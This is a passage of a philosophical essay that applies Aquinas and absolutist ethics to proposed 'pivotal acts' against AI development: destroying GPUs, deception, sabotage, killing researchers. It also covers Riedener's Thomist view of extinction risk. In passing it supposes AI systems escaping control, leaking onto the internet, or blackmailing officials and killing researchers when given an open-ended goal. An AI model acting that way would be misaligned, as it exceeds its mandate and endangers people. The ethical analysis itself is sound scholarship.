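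Kavka noticed that an intention can do good before anyone acts on it, by deterring others, and Critch that it can also do harm before anyone acts on it. Critch's predictions are plausible, but he has little evidence for them, since he reports that the successful AI companies do not hold the plan. A person who thinks extinction almost certain could also accept all his predictions and answer that a nastier race is a small harm to accept for a chance to prevent it.

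Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware quickly, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices, for emergencies like an AI leaking onto the internet. But he does not want AI companies to be the ones planning to build them. He later suggested that many states and companies could each install part of such a system, so that nobody changed the whole world alone. Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how the operators would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are.

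That is a fair challenge, since dividing an act among many institutions does not make it gentle. But it does change who decides, and for Aquinas that can determine whether the act is just.

The term "pivotal act" became popular after 2020 and lost its precision. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* complains that most people picked it up from context and never read the definition. A reply proposed dropping the term because it "nudges people to come up with heroic actions", which is mostly not how people make complex systems safer. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are*, defended the term against readers who took it to mean using AI to take over the world. Yudkowsky now argues that only law can prevent extinction, and under MIRI's draft treaty governments would do what he once expected whoever had the strongest AI to do.

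### Foreseen deaths when the machines stop

An expected-value calculation gives a single verdict on a pivotal act as a whole, whereas Aquinas would ask what the developer chooses to do at each stage, and that choice differs between stages.

Destroying chips is the least objectionable part, since it is not an evil kind of act and an urgent and evident need might excuse it. But burning every GPU on Earth goes far beyond the large clusters that train the most advanced AI. People also use GPUs to play games, forecast the weather and produce images from medical scanners. Yudkowsky includes them all because, he argues, chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker groups will be able to build something deadly. However, MIRI's limit of 16 advanced chips would leave nearly every home and hospital alone, and if that limit is strict enough, burning the GPUs it allows would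 be needless force.

Some people would die because the machines stopped. Doctors without working scanners would miss strokes and internal bleeding, and forecasters might give a coastal town too little warning of a storm. The developer would not want these deaths, and the deaths would not help prevent a dangerous AI, so he would need a proportionate reason to accept them. Someone who expected extinction within a year could claim to have such a reason even if 100,000 patients died before hospitals recovered.

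The developer cannot reasonably claim that strokes killed the patients and he did not. That defence would be reasonable if he had only stopped lending hospitals his own equipment, but he destroyed equipment that belonged to them. Similarly, a man who smashes another person's ventilator cannot blame the death on lung disease. The secrecy of the plan makes matters worse, because hospitals that receive no warning cannot prepare.

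Aquinas may have been stricter about such deaths than the later doctrine of double effect. Weiss (2017), in *Aquinas’s opposition to killing the innocent*, questions the usual assumption that Aquinas, like the just war writers before and after him, accepted the deaths of innocents as a sometimes necessary tragedy. A passage in *Homicide* supports this doubt. It discusses Jesus's parable of the farmer who tells his servants not to pull up the weeds in his field, in case they uproot the wheat too. Aquinas takes this to mean that rulers should let the wicked live when killing them would also kill good people, for instance because the wicked are hiding among the good.

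Applied strictly, this rule would forbid the night strike on the data center and a pivotal act that killed even a few patients. But Aquinas is discussing punishment, which a ruler can leave to God at the last judgment. He does not say whether a ruler must also hold back when the wicked are about to kill everyone. Also, the people at an AI company are not condemned criminals.

### Deceiving the people who might say no

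A developer who plans a pivotal act can hardly announce it. Aquinas would let him keep quiet, but silence is unlikely to be enough. Officials, investors and most of the staff will ask what the system is for. Factory workers will have to make the tiny machines without knowing their purpose.

Lying to one's own government about this is worse than the saboteur's use of a false name, because officials could approve or forbid the plan and the lie prevents them from doing either. Critch's example of a media campaign is less clear. If the company tells voters the truth about a competitor's product and asks for a law, it is taking part in ordinary politics. But if its AI writes thousands of messages under invented names, the company is lying about who is speaking, even if everything else in the messages is true.

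The fact that the AI told the lies does not excuse the developer. In *Homicide*, Aquinas says that a deed belongs to the person who authorizes it. He compares an official who carries out a judge's order to a sword in the judge's hand, a comparison that fits a machine better than it fits an executioner.

A developer who gives an AI the goal and lets it find the method faces a further difficulty. An AI ordered to stop anyone else from building a superintelligence might burn chips, but it might also blackmail officials or kill researchers. If the developer does not know which of these he has authorised, he cannot claim that the object of his act was only to destroy machines. To claim that, he would have to specify the permissible methods and be confident that the AI would keep to them. Yudkowsky thinks nobody is on course to achieve that kind of control.

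### Judging without authority

Even if the developer solves all of this, so that his AI destroys only dangerous hardware, harms nobody and tells no lies, he has still decided what the whole world may build and enforced that decision.

Aquinas discusses this kind of wrong in *Whether judgment is rendered perverse by being usurped*. He says a judge interprets the law by applying it to a particular case, and interpreting a law belongs to the same authority as making it. He concludes that it is unjust to force someone to submit to a judgment that comes from anyone but the public authority, just as it would be unjust to force someone to obey a law that no public authority had approved.

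He considers the objection that justice loses nothing when the wrong person declares what is just, because truth is still truth whoever tells it. He replies that a person who hears the truth remains free to accept it or not, whereas a judgment binds him. So a company wrongs nobody by publishing its evidence about the danger, however bluntly, but it usurps the role of a judge if it enforces its conclusion on its competitors.

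Another objection matters more to AI, because a pivotal act's defenders usually rely on being right. The objector says that a judge needs justice and knowledge as well as authority, yet nobody calls a judgment unjust merely because the judge lacks the virtue of justice or does not know the law. A lack of authority, he concludes, should not always make a judgment unjust either. Aquinas answers that knowledge and justice are qualities of the individual, but public authority is what gives a judgment its power to compel. A developer may therefore understand AI better than any minister, and have purer motives, without gaining any right to coerce people. If he correctly raises his estimate of the danger from 10% to 99%, he knows more but still has no jurisdiction.

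Defenders of pivotal acts answer that somebody has to act. One has written that it would be great if society were handling the problem, but that since it is not, the task falls to whoever happens to be at ground zero. He adds that committees make poor decisions. Both points may be true, but they concern who is able to act, whereas Aquinas asks who has the right to act. The absence of a world government does not give a company in California jurisdiction over a laboratory in Shenzhen, because the competitors live under governments of their own.

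Aquinas also has to explain the biblical story in which Moses, with no public office, kills an Egyptian who was beating a Hebrew. He suggests that Moses may have acted on divine inspiration, or may have defended the man without using excessive force. He also gives Augustine's view that Moses sinned, but that the deed showed his promise, as weeds show that soil is fertile before anyone has sown it. In the Book of Acts, Moses supposes that his people will understand that God is rescuing them through him, but they do not. A developer who expects the world to thank him afterwards could be similarly mistaken.

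The explanation from defence allows some pivotal acts. Disabling an AI that is already attacking people is ordinary defence, which doesn't require public office. Aquinas quotes Ambrose, a fourth-century bishop, who said that a man who could ward off a blow aimed at his neighbor and does not is as much at fault as the striker. Critch's emergency devices would be legitimate in such a case even if a company used them. The explanation does not cover acts against competitors who are training a system that might one day escape, because they have not attacked anyone.

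A company that did this in its own country would also come close to what Aquinas calls sedition. In his account, in New Advent's *Question 42. Sedition*, war is fought against foreigners and strife between a few individuals, while sedition sets one part of a people against another. It includes preparing to fight as well as fighting. It is always gravely wrong because it attacks the unity that a people has through shared law and a common good. Those who start it sin most, but those who follow them also sin, which would include engineers who knew the plan and kept working.

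A sincere belief that the country is in danger is no excuse for sedition. In *A Thomistic Just Rebellion Analysis of the U.S. Capitol Insurrection*, Moats applies Aquinas's distinction between sedition and just rebellion to the crowd that attacked Congress on 6 January 2021, and concludes that it committed sedition. Many in the crowd believed they were saving the republic from a stolen election.

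Aquinas allows people to overthrow a tyrant, because a tyrant rules for his own benefit and is himself guilty of sedition. A developer might argue that a government is tyrannical if it lets companies risk everyone's lives in return for tax revenue and campaign donations. That argument would have some force if companies had bought the government outright, but a government that has merely underestimated a danger is mistaken, not tyrannical. Aquinas adds that even a revolt against a real tyrant is wrong if the people suffer more from the disturbance than they did from him, and few disturbances would be larger than destroying the world's computers.

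If the developers succeeded, they could veto a technology in every country, and nobody could remove them. They might use that power well. Under Aquinas's definition they would become tyrants only if they used it for their own benefit, but by then nobody could do much to stop them.

A government could fix part of the defect by banning the hardware by law and ordering the company to enforce the ban. Its authority would cover only its own territory, so it would need the right to use force abroad to enforce the ban elsewhere.

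### The argument for building first

To carry out a pivotal act with a powerful AI, someone must first build the powerful AI, which is what people are afraid of. Many developers who plan no such act also say that they must build it before someone worse does. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in 2015 that if nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and that year they and others founded OpenAI. In 2021 several of its senior staff left to found Anthropic, which has said that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have companies focused on safety at the frontier. Musk founded a third company, xAI, in 2023. Each time, founders who thought they could be trusted more than the existing developers added another competitor to the race.

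Building a superintelligence before a more careless rival does can raise the risk of extinction, even if the first system is safer, because the rival may still build one afterwards. Suppose the careful developer's system has a 10% chance of killing everyone and the rival's has a 20% chance. If both developers build one, the chance that humanity survives is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the careful developer has raised the risk from 20% to 28%.

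He lowers the risk only if his system also stops the rival's. If *s* is the probability that it does, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − *s*) × 0.2, which is below 20% only when *s* exceeds about 44%. If his entry into the race makes the rival hurry, so that the rival's system has a 30% chance of killing everyone, *s* must exceed about 63%.

An argument for building first therefore depends on something like a pivotal act. The act could be peaceful. The careful developer might win the rival's customers, share safety methods that the rival would gladly use, or persuade governments by showing them what his system can do. But if he cannot explain how his success would stop or improve the rival's project, he has only added his own 10% to the danger.

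The Pauline principle does not immediately settle the question, because a developer who takes this gamble does not intend to kill anyone. Augustine forbade committing a lesser sin to prevent someone else's greater one, but this applies only if building the system is itself a sin. Building a machine is not wrong in itself, but it becomes wrong if the builder imposes the danger without sufficient reason or care. A rival's likely behavior can be one of the builder's reasons, though it could not help justify murder.

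### Riedener's Thomist argument

Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, gives the fullest account of what Aquinas's principles imply about such dangers. Riedener, a philosopher then at the University of Zurich, starts from the utilitarian case. If the population stays at 10 billion, each person lives for 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years, 100 million billion people will live in the future. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth a billion lives. He thinks Christians should agree that reducing this risk is extremely important, but for other reasons. He considers only cases in which humanity causes its own extinction before any non-human intelligence succeeds it, and he asks what humanity as a whole ought to do.

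His first reason comes from natural law, the moral order that Aquinas thought people could read from their God-given inclinations. One of these is to have and raise children. Individuals may remain celibate, but Aquinas says the multitude has a duty to continue the species. If humanity destroyed itself, it would fail in this duty collectively and forever. It would also fail in everything else it exists to do, since people have to be alive to seek truth or live together well.

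He then turns to pride, which Aquinas, following Augustine, considered the most serious sin. The proud person reaches above his proper place, and decisions over life and death belong to God. If people died out because they lost control of a technology, they would have overestimated their mastery of it and, in effect, made a decision about the lives of everyone who might have come after them.

The remaining reason is the special value of human beings. Aquinas held that humans are the only creatures with bodies who bear God's image, because only they can know him. A universe without humans would lack a kind of goodness that no number of contented nonhuman animals could replace.

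This last reason is weaker when the danger is AI. In most stories of AI catastrophe, the machine outlives its makers, and Riedener asks, without answering, whether a universe with a more perfect form of reason in it would be poorer or richer. His restriction to extinction without a successor therefore leaves out many of the scenarios that worry Yudkowsky. The argument from natural law still holds, since an AI cannot carry on the human species. The argument from pride applies even better to AI than to most other technologies, and also to a developer who would save humanity by seizing control of it.

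Riedener next considers reasons why a Christian might do nothing about the risk of extinction. One is that God might be expected to prevent it. Riedener replies that believers still check their brakes, and that the Bible's visions of the end include a great deal of war. Another is that double effect permits the risk because nobody intends extinction. He calls this "a non-starter", pointing out that a professor may not speed over a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting, however laudable his aim.

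Riedener relies mainly on Aquinas's article on accidental killing in *Homicide*. Aquinas says that a person who accidentally causes a death is guilty if he was doing something unlawful or was careless, but not if he was doing something lawful with due care. Riedener combines this with the article on self-defence and concludes that a person may accept an unintended harm only if the expected good is proportionate to it, the harmful act is necessary for that good, and he takes due care. He argues that humanity fails this test because safety research and international agreements would reduce the danger while giving up few of the technologies' promised benefits.

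He also denies that extinction is too remote to matter. Aquinas lets people favor those close to them when they do good, but Riedener regards avoiding extinction as a perfect negative duty, meaning a strict duty not to do something, rather than a way of doing good to others. People owe such duties equally to everyone, so it is just as wrong to do something that will kill a person in a thousand years as something that will kill him in a month. For the same reason, a company that recklessly endangers the world cannot make up for it by doing good elsewhere, such as by funding malaria clinics.

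Under double effect, a company may weigh the harm against benefits that come from the dangerous activity itself, such as curing diseases with its AI, because these are the good that the act is meant to achieve. Riedener's duty is strict in that giving to charity doesn't exempt anyone from it, but deciding whether someone has broken it still involves some weighing.

### From humanity to one company

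Riedener admits that his collective point of view is controversial, and adopting it makes a difference when a single company decides what to do. Humanity can keep its duty not to destroy itself only by limiting the dangers its members create, so reducing the risk is part of taking care. A company keeps the same duty by not endangering people itself. Reducing the danger from its rivals would be a way of helping. Helping is admirable, but people may weigh the duty to help against other duties and may pursue it only by permissible means. A developer therefore cannot claim that a strict duty to prevent extinction requires him to build first, because his strict duty concerns his own system.

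This also removes an argument for violence that Riedener's conclusion might seem to support. A strict duty to prevent extinction would compete with the strict duty not to kill. But prohibitions can all be obeyed at once, as Finnis said, so a person can refrain from both building a dangerous AI and committing murder. Someone who kills a researcher to stop the research breaks their own duty in order to prevent what another person might do.

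The condition of necessity is also harder to apply to a company than to humanity. Humanity could slow down tomorrow if everyone agreed, whereas a company that slows down alone may only fall behind. But before it builds, a company can support a treaty, publicly promise to stop if its rivals stop, and let outsiders inspect its work. It cannot claim that it had to build if it has tried none of these, and its case is stronger if it has tried them all and can explain how its system would make its rivals less dangerous.

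The developer would still be judging for itself that it is more careful than its competitors. Aquinas remarks in *Homicide* that nobody is a judge of himself, which is why a magistrate who may execute criminals may not execute himself for his own crimes. His case is different, but partiality is a problem here too, since each competitor has a financial interest in concluding that the others are worse.

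For comparison, suppose Riedener's professor speeds towards the crossing because a drunk driver is racing him there. He may be justified if he means to block the road and save the pedestrians, but if he only means to cross first, he adds a second car for them to avoid.

### Whether developers foresee extinction

In a footnote, Riedener worries that Aquinas's account of consequences might excuse developers altogether. Aquinas holds that foreseen evils make an act worse, but that unforeseen evils do so only if they follow from the nature of the act and in most cases, not if they follow "by accident and seldom". Riedener takes "foreseen" to mean known with certainty. Nobody is certain that AI will cause extinction, so on this reading extinction is unforeseen, and if it is also improbable, it does not count against the developer at all.

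He thinks this cannot be right, because throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if they would kill a passerby only 5% of the time. His explanation is that Aquinas lacked the concept of expected value, and he proposes interpreting the doctrine with that concept or something like it.

The stones are a good example, but Aquinas does not need the correction. In *Whether the consequences of the external action increase its goodness or malice*, he describes a man who foresees that many evils "may follow" from his act and does it anyway, which he says shows a more disordered will. Foreseeing an evil in this sense only requires having thought of it as a possible result. The man on the cliff who knows that people walk below has therefore foreseen their deaths. The rule about rare accidents applies only to people who never thought of the possibility.

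Amodei can hardly say that the danger never occurred to him, since he has given his own estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Developers who have given no figure are in a similar position if they heard the warnings and found them credible. A developer who heard the warnings but honestly judged the danger negligible is a harder case, because he may not believe that any evil will follow.

Aquinas discusses a biblical law under which the owner of an ox that habitually gores is liable to death if he was warned, failed to shut it in, and it killed someone. He explains that the law presumes the owner foresaw the killing. Likewise, a developer warned by competent people has to investigate before he dismisses the warning. If he investigates thoroughly and is still mistaken, he would probably be innocent under Aquinas's article on accidental killing, since he took due care.

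This reading makes developers more answerable than Riedener feared, without using expected value. But he was right to notice that Aquinas says foreseen possible evils make an act worse without saying how probable they must be before the act becomes wrong. Almost everything a person does, including driving, might kill someone, so some comparison of likelihood and gravity is unavoidable. Expected value is one way to make that comparison, and using it to judge a side effect does not commit anyone to using it to justify murder. Aquinas says in the same article that consequences cannot make an evil act good.

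### Whether the restriction matters in practice

Riedener notes that if killing an innocent scientist would reduce the risk of extinction, utilitarians should presumably kill him, but Thomists may not. Thomists also generally may not lie or steal to reduce the risk. But he thinks this "won't make much of a difference" in practice, because the obvious ways to reduce the risk are academic research and global measures for peace, sustainability and AI safety, and none of these seems to violate any constraint.

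He is right about most of what people do. Nearly everyone who works on AI safety does research, drafts policy or raises money, and a Thomist could take any of these jobs. Utilitarians also have practical reasons not to kill scientists, as Yudkowsky's argument against individual violence shows. If killing would not work, the two sides will usually agree not to kill.

The claim is weaker where the ordinary measures appear to be failing. Riedener wrote before Yudkowsky called for airstrikes and before Hendrycks and his colleagues proposed sabotage as a strategy, but people in the field had already been discussing pivotal acts for some time. Those who take such measures seriously tend to think that research will not finish in time, so the prohibitions rule out some of the few options they believe remain.

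The ban on lying matters even to people who would never consider violence. A campaigner may privately believe that the risk of extinction is 5% but say 50% because it brings in more signatures. A company's safety staff may tell a regulator that an inconclusive test was conclusive, hoping to get a dangerous rival shut down. Aquinas forbids even a small exaggeration in such a cause, though an expected-value calculation makes it look harmless or even obligatory.

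The global measures Riedener lists are also more morally troubling than they first appear. A treaty on AI has to specify what happens to a country that breaks it, and MIRI's draft provides for sabotage and, ultimately, military force. A Thomist could support the treaty but would have to reject any clause that allowed agents to kill researchers or aircraft to bomb a city, while a utilitarian would first ask whether such a clause worked.

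## Absolute rules when the facts are uncertain

A ban on killing the innocent is easiest to apply when everyone knows who is innocent. Officials considering drastic measures often do not know. The man they take for a saboteur may be an electrician, and someone may be asleep in the building they believe is empty. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that such doubts make absolutism untenable. Absolutism is the view that people may never do certain kinds of act, whatever is at stake.

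Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagined a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save the ten only by shooting the skier. The marksman believes that he may kill a deliberate attacker but never someone who endangers others by accident, and he cannot tell which the skier is. Many absolutists would let the marksman shoot in either case. On Anscombe's definition, even an unwitting skier is not innocent, because he is doing harm.

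The same difficulty arises outside the skier case. Suppose a truck is speeding towards a hospital, and the guards believe it carries a bomb. They can stop it only by shooting the driver dead. There is a 4% chance that he is a delivery man in a hurry, carrying only bed linen.

### Why a small chance causes trouble

If killing an innocent person is infinitely bad, then any chance of doing so is infinitely bad too, because a fraction of infinity is still infinite. The guards may not shoot, and a police officer may not fire at a gunman in a school, since there is always some chance that he is an actor in a drill nobody told her about. Almost every use of force would be wrong. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, adds that a one-in-a-billion chance of murder scores as badly as a certain murder, and that an act with some chance of breaking an absolute duty and some chance of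 fulfilling one has no defined score.

In *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, the American philosopher Michael Huemer asks whether you may take a small risk of killing an innocent person to save the rest of the world from destruction. An absolutist who tolerates no risk has to answer no, even if the risk is one in a trillion.

An absolutist could go to the other extreme and apply the rule only when he is certain that the victim is innocent. But people are almost never certain of anything, so the rule would almost never apply. If enough lives were at stake, the guards could shoot a driver they thought was 99% likely to be harmless.

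The obvious compromise is to set a limit on the risk, say 5%. An act with a higher chance than that of killing an innocent person is wrong however much good it would do. Below 5%, a good enough reason can justify it. The guards may then shoot, because the chance is only 4%.

### Two permitted acts that make a forbidden one

Now suppose that two trucks are heading for two hospitals. Each driver has a 4% chance of being innocent, and the chances are independent, so learning the truth about one driver would not change the probability for the other. The rule permits each shooting when it is judged separately. But the chance that both drivers are attackers is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, so if the guards shoot both, there is a 7.84% chance that they kill at least one innocent person. That is above the limit, so the rule forbids shooting both.

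An absolutist might reply that the guards should consider only one shot at a time. Jackson and Smith anticipated this by supposing that the marksman could hit two skiers with a single bullet. Similarly, the guards might have one missile that would destroy both trucks. Firing it would be a single act with a 7.84% chance of killing an innocent person, so the rule forbids it, although it permits two shots with the same results. It is hard to believe that the number of missiles matters so much.

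Nobody has a good reason for choosing a limit of 5% over 4% or 6%. *Absolutist AI* (2023) also objects that a flat limit ignores how many people might die, even though a small risk of killing a billion people is plainly worse than the same risk of killing one.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, showed that the problem affects any theory on which one consideration outweighs every possible quantity of another. He tested such theories against a principle he called "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If you may do one thing whether or not you do another, and may do the other whether or not you do the first, then you may do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases like a bomb that is safe if you cut either the red wire or the blue wire but explodes if you cut both, because whether you may cut one wire depends on whether you cut the other. The two trucks are not connected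 in this way, since shooting one driver does not make the other any more likely to be innocent.

Huemer thought that criminal trials showed the problem best, because almost everyone agrees that a court must not knowingly punish the innocent. If the chance of innocence in each conviction were just under one in 20,000, a thousandth of the 5% limit and lower than any real court achieves, courts would still punish about 50 innocent people in a million convictions. If the 5% limit applies to the whole series of convictions, a large country can have no criminal courts.

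Giving up absolutism does not remove every difficulty. In *The Implementation Problem for Deontology* (2016), Jackson and Smith extended their objection against absolutism to moderate views, on which a prohibition gives way when breaking it would do enough good.

### Attempts to save the limit

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch (2008) answered that the limit should apply to each person separately, because the prohibition rests on what an individual is entitled to object to. Neither driver faces more than a 4% chance of being killed while innocent, so the other's presence doesn't strengthen either one's complaint. On this view, the guards may shoot both, with two shots or one missile.

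This solves the case of the trucks, but the same conflict arises when one person faces several risks. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) describes a patient who needs three treatments, each with an acceptable chance of harming her. At 4% each, the chance that at least one harms her is 11.5%, which is too high, so the rule permits each treatment but forbids all three together.

Huemer found a worse consequence. Suppose the limit is 10% and a soldier in a just war can end it in one of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million civilians. Nobody in the ten cities faces more than a 10% risk, so the rule forbids shooting the brother but permits destroying the city. Anyone who applies the limit to each person separately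 needs another reason to condemn the missile strike.

Patrick Hawley, replying to Jackson and Smith in the same year, proposed first eliminating every option that exceeds the limit, then choosing the best of the rest. The guards must eliminate shooting both drivers, so they shoot one and let the other reach his hospital. This rule never contradicts itself, but the patients in one hospital die although the evidence against their attacker was just as strong. Lee-Stronach adds a case in which no option survives the first step. A doctor has thirty patients, each 90% likely to respond to drug A and 10% likely to respond to drug B, and the wrong drug does harm. The chance that all thirty respond to A is only 4%, so giving everyone A will almost certainly harm somebody. Giving everyone B is worse. She can't give some patients A and others B either, because she may not give any patient the drug she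 expects to be worse for that patient, yet any sensible doctor would give everyone A.

A cumulative limit must also specify whose risks to add together. Huemer points out that if other people's risks count, each trial anywhere in the country makes the next conviction harder to justify. If only a person's own risks count, a juror who has served before needs stronger proof to convict than a first-time juror on the same case.

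Tarsney accepts a limit and derives it from a principle that is hard to dispute: you should not choose an option if another has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of success, and a better chance of reaching some. He imagines someone with tickets to a big game who half remembers promising to help a friend paint her house. For an absolutist, keeping a promise ranks above any pleasure, and breaking one ranks below any inconvenience. If the chance that he promised is 50%, painting gives him a 50% chance of the best result and otherwise an inconvenience. Going to the game gives him a 50% chance of the worst result and otherwise a pleasant afternoon. Painting is at least as likely to reach every level of success and more likely to reach some, so the principle rules out the game. If the chance that he promised falls to 49%, the principle no longer rules it out, because the game now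 has the better chance of a result at least as good as a pleasant afternoon.

The limit in this simple case is therefore 50%. Tarsney notes that it resembles probabiliorism, an old position in Catholic moral theology that lets a person take a moral risk only if the act is more likely to be right than wrong. A 50% limit is far too lax for killing, since it would let a judge sentence a man to death when there was a 49% chance he was innocent. Tarsney treats the limit as a minimum and leaves absolutists free to defend a stricter one for graver wrongs.

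Tarsney judges each choice about the two trucks separately and denies that a series of choices needs a further verdict. Even guards with one missile make two decisions if they could spare either driver. But if the missile can only hit both trucks or neither, they make one decision, which is over the 5% limit. The guards may therefore use the missile on both trucks only if they could have used it on just one, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive.

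He argues that absolutists must accept a strange result somewhere. If someone may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, then a thousand people may each do so, although the chance that at least one innocent person dies is then about 99.996%. One person may also take all thousand risks, either one at a time or at once by pressing a single button. If this is still permissible when the risks are linked so that exactly ten of the targets are certain to be innocent, and then when the names of those ten are known, it is permissible to kill ten innocent people to save 10,000. An absolutist has to reject one of these steps, and none of them seems a good one to reject.

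Another solution is to stop treating the killing of an innocent person as infinitely bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a model in which such a killing counts as −1,000, while saving lives, however many, never counts for more than 100. Killing someone who is certainly innocent can then never be justified, but a risk of up to 10% can be when enough lives are at stake. Suppose that saving one hospital counts as 50 and saving both as 75. A 4% risk counts as −40, so shooting one driver is justified. Shooting the second adds only 25 and counts as another −40, so the guards should let him through. The verdicts no longer conflict, but the patients in the second hospital count for less because the guards have already saved the first.

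The ceiling also distorts choices that involve no killing. If saving a million people counts as 99.5 and saving all 8 billion as 100, then a sure rescue of a million is better than a 99% chance of rescuing everyone, which hardly anyone who worries about extinction would accept.

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves more generally that if an act's own features settle whether it is wrong, whatever the alternatives, then no rule for uncertain cases can meet a few reasonable conditions. The main ones are that some risks are permissible, that some risks short of certainty are not, and that the verdict is the same whether the conduct counts as one act or several. A theory that compares each act with the alternatives can meet them all. A Thomist cannot accept such a theory, because the Catholic tradition, as Jackson and Smith rightly describe it, prohibits acts independently of the alternatives.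 A Thomist therefore has to reject one of the conditions, and the third is the best candidate, since Aquinas thought it mattered what a person was choosing each time.

### What a person aims at and what he risks

Most of these replies treat the prohibition as a ban on causing death. Defenders of double effect can answer that it bans only choosing to kill an innocent person. Someone driving a friend to the airport might hit a pedestrian, but he is not running a small risk of committing murder.

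This reply answers the objection for every harm that is a side effect, such as the technicians' deaths in the night strike. Adding risks together causes no paradox either. If a commander orders ten strikes, each with a 4% chance of killing a passer-by, the chance that at least one passer-by dies is about 34%. He has to consider that total when judging whether the campaign is proportionate, but no fixed limit applies to it.

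Jackson and Smith objected that people cannot be certain of their own intentions. Huemer thinks defenders of double effect could answer this by counting only conscious intentions. His more serious objection concerns people like the guards, who mean to kill the driver without knowing whether he is innocent. He imagines a pilot who bombs a city to frighten its government and then claims he never intended to kill innocent people. The pilot says he intended to kill the inhabitants but did not care whether they were innocent, and that his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers.

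Huemer is right that no defender of double effect could accept this excuse. The rule has to cover anyone who intentionally kills people he has good reason to believe innocent. But then someone has to decide how good the reason must be, which brings back the problem of where to set the limit.

Catholic moralists faced this kind of doubt long before Jackson and Smith. Their usual example was a hunter who sees movement in a thicket and does not know whether it is a deer or a man. They held that he may not shoot. John Paul II argued similarly in his 1995 letter *Evangelium Vitae* that the mere probability that an embryo is a person is enough to forbid killing it. This is close to tolerating no risk, but it applies only to deliberate killing, so it does not forbid ordinary risks such as driving to the airport.

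Applied strictly, a rule against firing without certainty would forbid soldiers and police officers to fire at anyone, because they can never rule out every mistake. The hunter loses only a deer by holding his fire, but if the guards wrongly hold theirs, a hospital blows up. A more workable standard is the one courts use, proof beyond reasonable doubt, applied here to whether this person is an attacker. If each driver meets that standard, the guards can shoot both without contradiction, because Tarsney is right that they are making two decisions about two men. Likewise, a judge can convict on strong evidence, knowing that courts somewhere will make mistakes, without ever punishing a man he knows is innocent.

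This combination also explains what is wrong with Huemer's random missile. The soldier aims at a city full of people he knows to be innocent, so the missile is forbidden, however small its chance of hitting any particular one of them. Tarsney's sequence has to stop once the person pressing the button knows that exactly ten of the targets are innocent. Absolutists have to explain why that knowledge matters so much when an innocent death was already almost certain. They can say that shooting a group known to contain innocent people means choosing to kill them along with the rest, whereas a thousand separate judgements, each made on good evidence, are a thousand attempts to stop attackers. Some readers will find that distinction too fine. Reasonable doubt is also vague, so absolutists give up the precise limit they wanted, but their rule still has no exceptions when people are known to be innocent.

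### Three doubts about a drastic measure

People who argue about measures against AI may be unsure whether a catastrophe will come, whether a measure would prevent it, or whether the people it harms are innocent. They often speak of these uncertainties as if they were one.

The first two doubts together determine how much good a measure can be expected to do, so they matter a great deal for the night strike, which needs a proportionate reason. But only doubt about the victim's innocence bears on whether a deliberate killing is the murder of an innocent person. A forecast would affect that question only if training a dangerous system already counted as attacking people, which Aquinas's account of defence does not allow.

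Suppose an employee of an AI company has stolen a dangerous system and is about to release it to kill people. The security service is 99% sure that the release would cause human extinction. Only two employees had access, and the evidence points 60 to 40 towards a woman nobody can find. The other employee is asleep in a house the service has surrounded. If he is the thief, killing him will prevent the release, but the service has no time to question him.

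The expected-value formula favors killing him. There is a 40% chance that he is the thief and a 99% chance that the thief would otherwise kill everyone, so his death would save about 3.2 billion lives in expectation, against a 60% chance of killing one innocent man. An absolutist must refuse under a 5% limit, Tarsney's minimum of 50% or the standard of a criminal court. If the service became certain that the release would cause extinction, the expected benefit would rise slightly, but the chance that the sleeping man is innocent would still be 60%. The objection that the prohibition itself gives way when everyone may die is an argument for abandoning absolutism and has nothing to do with uncertainty.

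Doubt about who the victim will be raises a different problem. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* presents a thought experiment by the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk, in which three people are shut in suitcases. Two are on a railway track and one is on a footbridge above it, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would stop the train and cut each person's chance of dying from two in three to one in three, so all three have a reason to want it. The same argument applies to extinction. If a lottery chose 1,000 people out of 8 billion to die, and their deaths lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, everyone would run a one-in-eight-million risk of being chosen in return for a one-in-a-hundred cut in their risk of dying in an extinction.

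This is a hard case for absolutists, who have to condemn an act that is in everyone's interest before the draw. They can answer that whoever carries out the lottery still has to kill 1,000 people he knows to be innocent, and that a fair draw does not change what he does to them. But the argument does not support the measures that people have proposed or imagined against AI, because none of them would choose victims by lot from all 8 billion people. The coalition that bombs a residential district picks the capital of a rival country, so its own citizens share the benefit without any risk of being chosen.

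## Whether the prohibition gives way when everyone might die

The security service could not tell whether the man asleep in the house was the thief. Suppose now that there is no doubt about the facts. An AI system has escaped control and will kill everyone on Earth tonight. Its builders linked its off switch to a night porter's heart monitor, and it will shut down only after his heart has been stopped for an hour. The porter knows nothing about this and is innocent by any definition. A policewoman who knows all this is standing next to him with a gun, under orders from her government to do whatever is necessary.

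Nobody has proposed a measure like this, and no real person will ever be so sure of the outcomes. The case is useful because it removes most of the objections to drastic measures. The forecast is certain, the killing will work, nothing else will, and a public authority has ordered it. The only objection left is the ban on killing the innocent, when one life is at stake against 8 billion.

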